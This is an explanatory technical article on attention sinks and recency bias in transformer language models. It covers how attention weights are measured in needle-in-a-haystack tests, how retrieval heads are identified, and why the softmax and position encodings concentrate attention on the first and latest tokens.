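# Attention sinks and recency bias as evidence of what attention layers do over long contexts

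## How attention reads a long context, and the two patterns at its ends

Attention sinks and recency bias are two patterns in how trained language models distribute attention over a text. *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most large language models use. A transformer predicts the next word from the words before it, largely by taking weighted averages over those earlier words. When researchers plot the weights for a long document, they usually find a large share on the first word or two and another large share on the last few, with the remainder spread over the words in between, which make up nearly the whole document.

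A layer's attention pattern is easy to measure. If one layer puts much of its weight on a distant sentence that holds the answer to a question, and another puts its weight on the last dozen words, this might suggest that the first retrieves information and the second combines neighbouring words. Engineers who build models for long documents choose layer types partly based on this inference, so it matters whether it is sound.

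### From text to attention weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and they alternate with feed-forward networks, which process each token separately.

Each of these layers adds its output to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At every token position, it is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added there. A layer therefore affects the prediction only through what it adds, and if that is close to zero, the stream barely changes.

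An attention layer holds several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three vectors from the residual stream at each token. The query represents what would be useful at the current position. The key represents what a token has to offer, and the value is the content that the token hands over. The head scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into weights. For the token at position $i$ reading a token at position $j$:

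$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key (64 in the original transformer). Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and the head's output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors.

The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. A model learning to predict the next token must not read it, so the designers set the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into zero. The mask also means that in a text of 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 positions can read the first token, but only the last position can read the last token.

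A small example shows how the weights behave. Take the fourth token of a five-token text, with invented scores:

| Token | Scaled score | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| 4 (current) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| 5 (later, masked) | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

The weights sum to 1 whatever the scores are. Subtracting 10 from all four visible scores leaves every weight unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. So even when nothing in the text is relevant, a head must still distribute a total weight of 1 across the visible tokens.

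The weights are also relative. If the first token's score drops from 3 to 0, the current token's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.61, even though its own score is unchanged. The attention a layer gives to recent tokens therefore depends partly on how much the first token receives, which affects any comparison between two layers.

### Position: RoPE, NoPE and sliding windows

Only the mask in the formula depends on word order. A query and a key have the same dot product whether they are three tokens apart or three thousand, unless the model builds position into them. The 2017 transformer added a position vector to each token at the input. Many later models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which acts inside each head.

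RoPE splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query stands at position $m$ and the key at position $n$, one pair of arrows contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha + (m-n)\varphi\big)$$

to the score, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the arrows before rotation and $\varphi$ is the rotation per token, which differs from pair to pair. Only the distance $m-n$ enters. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, the rotation also leaves the lengths of the vectors unchanged.

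Two papers differ on whether this favours nearby tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes the common relative encodings as ways of creating a recency bias, since they lower scores as distance grows. *LLM Biases* (2026) says that under RoPE, two tokens with identical keys can get different scores at different distances, but the nearer one need not score higher. This is because a few more tokens of distance can raise or lower the cosine, depending on $\alpha$.

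As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, a NoPE ("no position embedding") layer gets no position vector and applies no rotation, but the causal mask still gives the computation a direction. The third token can attend to three tokens and the fourth to four, and a model can learn something about order from that alone.

Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens and gives anything further back a weight of exactly zero. This takes less computation than full attention, which grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues suggested the idea in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses a window of 128 tokens, while *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,096 for a model built at Cohere.

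Few designers now use the same kind of attention in every layer. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists current hybrid models. Gemma 4 and Mimo-v2 mix full attention with sliding windows. Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K3 mix it with linear attention, which carries forward a fixed-size summary instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Designers commonly use three sliding-window or linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, betting that a few full-attention layers can handle all the long-range dependencies.

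### Retrieval, local aggregation and the needle test

Long-distance work here means retrieval, which is fetching specific information from a distant place in the context because it matches what is needed now. A layer that retrieves must choose where to attend based on content, so if a fact moves from page 3 to page 30, the layer's attention moves with it. What the layer adds to the residual stream must also carry the fact, so that removing this addition makes the answer worse.

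Local aggregation means combining information from the nearest tokens into the current token's representation, as when the vector at "York" encodes that the previous word was "New". The output of a layer that does only this would depend on the nearby tokens and stay the same if all the others were removed.

Both definitions concern what information moves and what depends on it. Attention weights are evidence about this, but a high weight alone doesn't satisfy either definition. One layer can also do both jobs, using different heads for each.

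The standard test of retrieval is the "needle in a haystack" test, or needle test. The experimenter inserts one sentence containing a fact (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text and asks about the fact at the end. Repeating this with the needle at different depths and with texts of different lengths shows where the model finds the fact and where it misses it. Yang and colleagues ran every combination of depth and length 16 times with different random text, so that one unusually easy text wouldn't decide the result.

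The test is a crude measure of ability. The models in *LeRoPE* (2026) had already saturated the single-needle version within their training length, so that paper's evaluation adds as many as 31 decoy facts. Yang and colleagues concede that the test covers only basic long-context ability. It is still useful for studying attention because the experimenter knows exactly which tokens hold the answer, whereas nobody can say beforehand which tokens a model should read in an ordinary document. The attention mass on the needle is the sum of the weights on the answer tokens.

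### The two patterns

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws far more attention than its content explains. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a sink must contribute little as well as receive high attention. A name that is central to a story may therefore receive a lot of attention without being a sink. A marker that opens every text has no meaning of its own, yet the survey reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads.

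Recency bias is the tendency of attention weights to concentrate on the latest tokens. It is easy to confuse with the recency gap, which measures behaviour. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, compute the gap as accuracy when the evidence lies in the last quarter of the context minus accuracy when it lies in the first quarter. Neither definition implies the other. A model could put most of its attention on the last tokens and still find the evidence wherever it lies, provided the little attention that remains goes to the right place.

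Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues observed the sink before it had a name, in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). They examined all 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words and reads in both directions. They fed it 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each at most 128 tokens long, and averaged the attention weights. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five did the same with the next one. More surprisingly, the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage, received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. An even split would give a token that occurs twice in 128 about 1/64 of the attention, so the separator received more than thirty times its even share.

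Clark and colleagues guessed that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its job does not apply. In one head, for example, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also considered that the separator might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. That would require heads to attend broadly over the passage when they process the separator, but over 90 percent of the attention from separators went to separators. They then estimated how much small changes in attention to the separator would affect BERT's predictions, and from layer 5 upwards the effect was very small. This fits the no-op guess well, though it does not show what a large change would do.

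Four years later, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) were trying to run chatbots on endless text and found that models broke down once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Their attention maps of Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 sentences, showed both patterns. Recent tokens got more of the attention in the bottom two layers, and the first token dominated in all the layers above. The sentences were only 16 tokens long, so the maps alone are weak evidence about long contexts. When the researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still attended to them heavily, which suggests that the cause is position rather than meaning. They argued that because attention weights must sum to 1, a head that finds no good match must still assign its weight to some tokens, and they called the tokens that receive this surplus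 "attention sinks".

### From weights to functions

Yang and colleagues used these observations to infer what different layers do. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model that alternates RoPE and NoPE layers, hid a needle about halfway through a long text, and summed the attention from the final tokens to each part of the context. In the NoPE layers, attention peaked clearly on the needle, with a sink on the first ten tokens and little attention to the end. In the RoPE layers, almost no attention went to the needle and a great deal went to the end. The researchers concluded that a "division of labor" had arisen in training without being specified, with NoPE layers retrieving and RoPE layers combining local text.

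On this reading, a layer with high attention mass on the needle is retrieving, and a layer with high mass on recent tokens is aggregating local information. Under Clark and colleagues' no-op idea, a head fixed on the first token, the sink, does nothing. Yang and colleagues used this reading to design a model that did better on the needle test than their pure RoPE baseline.

It is also disputed. Liu and colleagues trained small hybrids in which half the heads in each layer use NoPE and the other half use RoPE, a sliding window or linear attention. In the RoPE version, the NoPE heads put high weight on the needle more often, as one would expect from the rule. But when the researchers added random noise to one group of heads at a time, they found, contrary to their expectations, that noise in the position-biased heads hurt performance on long-context tasks more than noise in the NoPE heads in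 every version.

Rizwan and colleagues describe two competing interpretations of the sink as well. Some researchers think it is a null position, used when no token is worth attending to, while others think the model stores information there for later use. Both interpretations predict the same heavy weight on the first token, so we cannot use that weight to choose between them. Elhage and colleagues' analysis of attention heads gives a reason for caution about all of these inferences. Which tokens a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes, and an attention map shows only which tokens.

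## Measuring where attention falls in trained models

For a text of 1,000 tokens, one attention head produces about half a million weights, and Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024 heads. Researchers therefore reduce the weights to a few summary numbers. Because each summary discards information, two reasonable summaries can lead to opposite labels for the same layer.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the mean attention mass on the first token. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. For a model with $L$ attention layers of $H$ heads each, reading a text of $n$ tokens, Rizwan and colleagues compute

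$$m_1 = \frac{1}{LH(n-1)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a^{(\ell,h)}_{i1}$$

The last sum starts at the second token because the first can attend only to itself, so its weight there is always 1.

To interpret a value of 0.5, we need to know what an even spread of attention would score. Rizwan and colleagues compare it with $1/n$, the share each token gets when attention spreads evenly over the whole text. At 160 tokens, 0.5 is eighty times that share. This overstates the concentration, because early tokens have few others to attend to. Under an even split, the second token would give the first a weight of 1/2, the third would give it 1/3, and so on down to 1/160. These weights average 0.029, so 0.5 is about 17 times the even share.

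Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count heads instead of averaging weights. For each head they take the mean weight on the first token, $\alpha$, and then report the share of heads in which it exceeds a cut-off $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(\ell,h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{Sink}^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{1}\big[\alpha^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\big]$$

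The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. They chose a cut-off of 0.3 for texts of 64 tokens, and they concede that there is no principled way to pick the best value. If attention were split evenly, the first token would get 0.074 at that length, so a head counts once its first token gets about four times that share. A head at 0.31 counts the same as one at 0.99, and a head at 0.29 counts as 0.

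Both measures cover only the first token. In a needle test we can divide the whole context into segments instead. For a segment $S$ and a set $Q$ of positions from which the head reads, the attention mass is

$$M_S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

Yang and colleagues used four segments (the first ten tokens, the needle, the remaining context, and the question with its answer), and they base their conclusion that NoPE and RoPE layers do different jobs on this measure. *RePo* (2025), which introduces a method for giving tokens new positions, uses three: the needle, the question with the start of the answer, and the rest. It reports that this method puts more attention mass on the needle than RoPE or NoPE does. But the third segment contains both the sink and the irrelevant text, so less mass there could mean either that the model attends less to the irrelevant text or merely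 that it has a weaker sink.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights, wherever they fall:

$$E_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens get the same amount. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret, since it gives the number of tokens over which an even split would have the same entropy. Rizwan and colleagues point out that low entropy reveals a sink even if the sink isn't on the first token. But a head that attends almost entirely to the previous token also has low entropy.

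Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, calculated the mean attention entropy for every length and depth of a needle test. They used Llama-2-7B with several methods of stretching RoPE beyond its training length. Errors often coincided with high entropy. Some of this is unsurprising, because longer texts are harder and their extra tokens also raise entropy. The better evidence is that at a fixed length, the depths with errors also had high entropy. Training on 32,000-token texts instead of 4,000-token ones, with the same total number of tokens, brought entropy mostly below 5 at a test length of about 64,000 tokens. An entropy of 5 corresponds to attention split evenly over about 150 tokens. Accuracy also improved, though the longer training texts could have caused the two changes separately.

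Finally, a top-$k$ hit rate ignores the size of the weights and uses only their order. It is the share of reading positions for which at least one needle token is among the $k$ tokens with the largest weights:

$$\text{Hit}_k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{Top}_k(i) \text{ contains a needle token}\big]$$

Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, apply the same hit-rate calculation to every sentence of a long text, with $k$ set to 50, to find sinks. They discard any sentence that is in the top 50 for at least 99 percent of the tokens the model generates, reasoning that text which constantly draws attention carries little information.

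Liu and colleagues combine hit rate with entropy. Their hybrid models that performed well over long contexts had a minority of NoPE heads that often hit the needle while aggregating the text coarsely, and a majority of position-biased heads with low entropy. The boundary between the groups moved when the researchers changed the proportion of NoPE heads, so it is doubtful that a cut-off found in one model will work in another.

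### One layer, several labels

Suppose, at the end of a 1,000-token needle test, one layer puts 0.40 of its attention on the first token, 0.35 on the last 64 tokens, 0.05 on the 20-token needle and 0.20 on the other 915 tokens. An even split would give each token 0.001.

| Segment | Tokens | Mass | Mass per token | Times an even split | Share without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 400 | excluded |
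| Needle | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 0.083 |
| Last 64 tokens | 64 | 0.35 | 0.0055 | 5.5 | 0.583 |
| Everything else | 915 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.333 |

By raw attention mass, this is a sink layer because the first token has the largest share. If every head behaves like the average, all of them exceed the 0.3 cut-off. If we exclude the first token and rescale the remaining 0.60 of the mass to 1, the last 64 tokens hold 58 percent of it, and the layer looks local.

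Each needle token gets more than eleven times as much attention as an ordinary token in the "everything else" row, even though the needle's share seems negligible by either count. We would expect this from a layer that finds the needle by its content, but also from one that gives extra attention to any sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings.

The hit rate depends on how each segment's weight is spread across its tokens, which the table doesn't show. If weights are equal within each segment, 65 tokens outrank every needle token, so the layer always misses at $k = 50$ and always hits at $k = 100$. If the whole 0.05 falls on a single digit of the answer instead, that digit ranks second, and the layer hits even at $k = 2$.

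With equal weights within segments, the entropy is 4.17, the same as an even split over 65 tokens. Excluding the sink from the calculation raises it to 5.84, or about 340 tokens. The same layer therefore looks fairly focused or diffuse depending on whether the sink is counted.

These figures are also averages over heads, so they can hide a strong candidate for a retrieval head. In a layer with ten heads, a needle mass of 0.05 could mean that every head puts 5 percent of its attention on the needle, or that one head puts half its attention there and the other nine put none.

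### Choices that move the result

Researchers disagree about how many tokens belong to the sink. Rizwan and colleagues count one, Xiao and colleagues kept four in memory, and Yang and colleagues set aside ten. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention from layer 3 onwards goes mostly to the two tokens whose vectors contain a few extremely large numbers. According to *House of Cards* (2024), which plots attention on a sample text in six models, these are the first token and the first full stop. Mistral-7B has the same pair, but in Llama-3-8B only the first token is a sink. A measure restricted to the first token will therefore undercount the sink in some models and count the rest toward whichever segment contains the first full stop.

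Su and colleagues describe a rule under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds the average total by some large factor, such as 1,000. Each position's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is also 1, and with a factor of 1,000 a sink must receive a total of more than 1,000. This is impossible in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, but in a text of 100,000 tokens a mean weight just above 0.01 is enough.

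Length affects the other measures too. The share of sink heads that Gu and colleagues measured tended to fall as texts grew longer, and it fell more clearly with stricter cut-offs. This may be because the softmax divides attention among more tokens in a longer text. Suppose the first token's score is 3 higher than every other token's. Its weight is then 0.57 in a 16-token sentence but only 0.005 among 4,096 tokens. To get half the attention at the longer length, its score would have to be 8.3 higher than the others. The 16-token maps of Xiao and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about long documents.

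The result also depends on which tokens' attention is measured. An average over all positions in a needle test includes thousands of tokens that come before the question, when nothing yet makes the needle relevant. The choice matters even among the tokens of the answer. Zhang and colleagues used attention from a model's written reasoning to select ten relevant sentences from a long context, then gave those sentences to the model a second time. They compared different choices of reasoning tokens, using the same attention weights each time. Llama-3.2-3B answered 62 percent of questions correctly when the attention came from the first ten tokens, 72 percent with ten random tokens, and 74 percent with all the tokens. The best result, 79 percent, came from the ten tokens whose prediction changed most when the researchers removed the context.

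Averages over layers can mislead, just as averages over heads can. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token got 46.7 percent of attention on average, but 83 percent in one layer. They recommend reporting the worst layer alongside the mean.

### Sinks across models and layers

With their cut-off at 0.3, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 77 percent of the heads in GPT2-XL, 92 percent in Llama-2-7B, 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 99 percent in Llama-3-8B. Sinks appeared even in Pythia-14M, which is some 500 times smaller than the last three. The share of heads with sinks was almost the same across 17 domains of text. Further training as a chatbot also changed it little, except in Mistral-7B, where it fell to 88 percent.

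On meaningless sequences of random tokens, between 70 and 91 percent of heads in the four models still had a sink. When the input was one token repeated 64 times, the share fell to zero in Mistral and both Llama models but was 62 percent in GPT2-XL.

The zero follows from how these models encode position. Mistral and Llama use RoPE and add no position vector at the input, so 64 copies of a token all enter the first layer as the same vector. Their value vectors are also identical, so any weighted average of them is the same, and every position leaves the layer with the same vector. The same thing happens in every later layer. Every copy acquires the internal features that normally set the first token apart, and the attention spreads among them. GPT-2 does add a position vector at the input, which keeps its first token different from the rest. These results qualify the conclusion Xiao and colleagues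 drew from their line-break experiment, that position matters more than meaning. In a RoPE model, the first token attracts this attention only if the model's computation also makes it different from the other tokens.

Xiao and colleagues used attention scores from before the softmax to profile the layers of Llama-2-7B, and found that attention is local in the first two layers and dominated by the first token in the layers above. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* also uses scores from before the softmax, and reports that in the deeper layers most are negative while those of the sink tokens are slightly positive. *House of Cards* plots the attention weights after the softmax for the first eight layers, averaged over heads, and the sink appears after an early layer in five of its six models. In the sixth, Gemma-2, attention goes mainly to nearby tokens and the averages show no sink,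 though a few individual heads might still have one.

The profile is a limited guide to what a layer does. If a layer counts as local when recent tokens get most of its attention and as idle when the first token does, 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers count as idle. Any differences in what those layers do must lie in the attention that doesn't go to the first token.

### A census of every head in Mistral-7B

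Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where attention falls outside the sinks for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. The measurements cover 102,400 reading positions in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens, taken from four novels. Oskin first set aside the sinks, which took 59.8 percent of the raw attention mass, then sorted the rest into twelve categories by the attended token's position and type, with a residual category for function words far back in the text. The table merges some of the smaller categories.

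| Where the attention falls | Share of non-sink mass |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one | 3.4% |
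| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |

The first five rows add up to 52.5 percent, so about half of the non-sink attention falls within 64 tokens. If we include the sinks, local text receives 21 percent of all attention and distant content words receive only 7 percent.

Although sinks take 60 percent of attention on average, a typical head seldom gives them nearly all of its attention. Oskin found that the median head puts at least 90 percent of its attention on sinks at 3.8 percent of positions, and a quarter of heads do so at more than 22.6 percent. Most heads usually divide their attention between the sink and something else, so we can't describe them as switched off 60 percent of the time.

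Heads also don't divide neatly into retrievers and local aggregators. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse, based on the share of attention mass in each head's largest category. For the median head, that category held just 23 percent of non-sink mass. Labeling every head by its largest category would make it look as if 490 heads, nearly half the total, mainly read distant content.

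That number depends heavily on how the categories are defined. Distant content is one category covering up to about 1,900 tokens, whereas local attention is split into five. A head that gave 20 percent of its attention to distant content and 15 percent to each of the five local categories would rank as a distant reader, even though 75 percent of its attention is local. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, 159 mixed two families, and 674 combined local attention with attention to distant words of both kinds.

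The mix of local and distant attention changes little with depth, which is the most relevant result for inferring what each layer does. In every group of layers Oskin compared, from the bottom of the model to the top, local attention held between 48 and 57 percent of the non-sink mass, and distant content held 18 or 19 percent. Only the sink's share varied a lot, at 84 percent in layer 2 and between 35 and 39 percent in layers 0 and 13.

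This makes raw attention maps misleading. If layers 2 and 13 both had the average mix, local tokens would get about 8 percent of all attention at layer 2 and about a third at layer 13. Someone comparing the two maps would conclude that recency bias is four times stronger at layer 13, when the only difference is the size of the sink.

### Which of these reads predict the next token?

We can't tell what attention is good for from its share alone, so Oskin tested each of the large categories as a source of predictions. For each category, Oskin built a simple rule from the 16 heads with the most attention mass in it. The main version of the rule finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the stretch the heads attend to and copies the token that followed it. A second version takes the token just after the attended stretch. Oskin added each rule to a fixed forecaster based on the words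 alone and measured how many percentage points closer the forecaster came to Mistral's own top prediction. To guard against lucky selections, Oskin chose the heads using one half of the novels and tested the rules on the other, then swapped the halves. This gave about 470,000 test positions in total.

Rules based on the current token, the previous one or those 9 to 16 back added at most 0.08 points. The category from 17 to 64 tokens back added a little under 0.3 points, while the best rule without any attention achieved 0.7 or more. Distant function words added at most 0.14 points, and Oskin concludes that they behave like another sink.

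Distant content did much better, with sixteen "reader heads" adding 1.56 points in one direction of the test and 1.60 in the other. Thirteen of the sixteen were the same in both halves, and all thirteen are in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32. Much of their gain comes from copying, since copying from the most recent earlier occurrence gives 0.59 and 0.74 points without attention. Four other rules that choose an occurrence from the text alone, for example by the longest match with the preceding words, gave between 0.83 and 0.96. The heads still added about 0.9 points on top of the best of these rules, so simple matching doesn't fully account for how they choose an occurrence.

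The heads seem to use information about the scene, beyond finding the longest match. In one case the current words were "said the", and the heads attended to "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier. In roughly four out of five cases where the heads were right and the longest match was wrong, the occurrence the heads chose shared no preceding token with the current text. The median distance in those cases was only 72 tokens in one half of the test and 127 in the other, so even the heads that attend to "distant" content often copy from a few sentences back.

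Oskin also measured how attention responds to repetition, controlling for distance. The measure, called lift, divides the weight on a token by the head's mean weight at the same distance, which cancels recency bias. Across all heads, a token that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token had a lift of 1.7. The lift was 3.8 when the last two tokens matched and 4.6 when three or more did. In one head at layer 18, the figures were 21, 176 and 147. Recency bias alone can't produce such differences, so lift is better evidence of matching by content than a large share of attention on distant words.

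The forecasting test gives high scores to heads whose reads can directly supply the next word. It doesn't measure how well a head builds up a representation for later layers. When attention to the previous token scores close to zero, the head doesn't forecast by copying, but it may still be essential to the reader heads higher up. Oskin makes a similar point, describing local attention as gathering information that the model might use.

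The census also differs from most long-context work in its conditions. Its windows are 2,048 tokens long, a sixteenth of Mistral-7B's maximum, and "far" starts at 65 tokens. Novels repeat names and phrases, which suits heads that copy, so computer code or legal contracts might give a different mix. The census also defines sinks very broadly, including the first 64 positions of every window, all newlines, and any token that receives more than 5 percent of the window's attention mass. A character's name that many later words attend to could exceed that threshold, and the census would then count useful attention as waste. Because the definition is so broad, the 60 percent isn't comparable with figures for the first token alone.

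### Finding retrieval heads by their attention

Two years earlier, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, had looked for heads that retrieve by watching models answer needle tests. They say that a head copies a needle token if two things happen at the same step. The token with the head's largest weight must belong to the needle, and the model must generate that same token as its next word. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

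$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers ran about 600 tests on each model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten depths. They chose needles whose answers the model couldn't already know. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score across the tests was above 0.1.

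In models from four families, between 3 and 6 percent of heads passed, while 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Scores in a base model and its later variants correlated above 0.8, even after training for longer contexts, so the same heads seem to do the copying before and after. Between families, the correlation was under 0.1. Some heads copied part of any needle, while others responded only to certain words. Llama-2-7B-80K, a version trained for longer texts, had 12 heads that copied at least one token in every context tested.

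In a model with 1,024 heads, 3 to 6 percent is roughly 30 to 60 heads. In Oskin's ranking of Mistral-7B, distant content is the largest category for 490 heads. The two counts are compatible because a head can spread a fifth of its attention over distant words without putting its largest weight on a word that the model is about to write. Oskin regards the sixteen reader heads as retrieval heads in Wu and colleagues' sense. A distant needle draws the most attention in the same region, with a peak at layer 15, but Oskin didn't check the overlap head by head.

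The cut-off of 0.1 is again a matter of choice, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats it as an adjustable setting. More seriously, the score counts only verbatim copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objects that it may miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, and other researchers have found that the selected heads carry over poorly to new domains. The score also misses any head that puts more weight on the sink than on the needle, because it counts a head only when the head's largest weight falls on the needle. The layer in the worked example would score zero even if the 5 percent of attention it gives the needle were enough to produce the answer.

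Wu and colleagues also found that when a model made up an answer instead of finding the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. The same head can therefore attend to the needle on one question and to the sink on the next. They take the first token to be a dummy that provides little signal, which fits well with the no-op idea that a retrieval head attends to the sink when it finds no match. If so, a strong sink averaged over ordinary text may only mean that the text rarely contained anything for the head to retrieve.

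### When attention and use come apart

Zhang and colleagues built a test in which a model can attend to a fact and then fail to state it. They hid two sentences in a long text, one giving Nancy's age as 92 and the other saying that Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy. Asked for Quinn's age, the model often recalled the second sentence but then wrote that it didn't know Nancy's age. Yet in the example they plotted, the first tokens of its reasoning had given heightened attention to both sentences. When the researchers used attention to select sentences and put them back into the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on such questions rose from 14 to 57 percent at 32,000 tokens.

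The attention weights evidently contained information about where the missing fact was. Judged by needle mass, the model had found the fact, but its answer didn't include it. The method didn't help on every task. The same model's accuracy stayed at 63 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage.

A model can also retrieve distant text while giving it little attention. In Oskin's tests with 128,000 tokens, successful reads of a distant needle put an average of 6.7 percent of attention on the distant text, and 23.5 percent at the peak layer. Judged by raw attention mass, most layers therefore seem to be attending to other text even when retrieval succeeds.

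Attention maps can show that a head's weight follows a fact when the fact moves, and a measure like lift can rule out distance as the explanation. But every map records a run in which all the other heads were also active. If ten heads attend to the needle, the answer might depend on all of them or on only one. Oskin disabled no heads in the census, and so calls the account of the reader heads "behavioral". After scoring their retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, because a high score alone couldn't show whether the model's answers depended on those heads.

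## Why attention gathers at the first and the latest tokens

The softmax and the way models encode position would lead a layer to put some attention on the first and latest tokens whatever its job was, so that part of the attention is not evidence of what the layer does. To judge how large that part is, we need to know why attention gathers at each end of the text, and the causes are mostly different for the two ends.

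### A budget that every head must spend

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it always attends to something. It can still take very little from the text if one token scores much higher than the rest and has a very small value vector.

Suppose the first token has a score of $s$ and $n$ other tokens all have a score of 0. The sink's share of attention is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

| Other tokens | Sink's share when $s = 8$ | Score needed for a share of one third |
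|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.27 | 8.3 |
| 128,000 | 0.02 | 11.1 |

With a score of 8, this head looks like a strong sink head at 1,000 tokens but appears to attend evenly to everything at 128,000, although nothing inside it has changed. The score must rise by about 0.7 each time the text doubles in length for the sink to keep the same share of attention.

A sink obstructs retrieval only slightly. Suppose a needle token must receive half of all attention in a context with 128,000 irrelevant tokens. Without a sink, it needs a score of 11.8. With a sink that would otherwise hold a third of the attention, it needs 12.2, and with one that would otherwise hold 90 percent, it needs 14.1. A large share on the first token when there is nothing to find is therefore weak evidence about whether the head would find a needle.

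All of this assumes that the first token contributes little content. Gu and colleagues found that in trained models its value vector is indeed much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key is also short, which should lower its attention score, but the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the score is still high. They describe this key as a bias, meaning that it gives the first token a fixed amount of score for every query.

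The budget argument doesn't explain recency bias. If 128,000 tokens had equal scores, the last 64 together would receive 0.05 percent of the attention. Any larger share must come from scores that depend on distance or content.

### A task that needs a sink

The budget argument shows that a head can use a sink to do nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that, for a certain kind of task, a head has no other way to do nothing.

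In this task, every sequence starts with a marker, and one later token, at a random position, is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all token vectors after the marker, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. The proof assumes that each vector labels its token as marker, trigger or ordinary, and that the rest of the vector is random content from a continuous distribution. It covers models made only of attention layers with one head each, and a model's error is its largest error on any sequence. As this error approaches zero in a one-layer model, the attention weight on the marker must approach 1 at every position other than the trigger, except in a fraction of sequences that also approaches zero.

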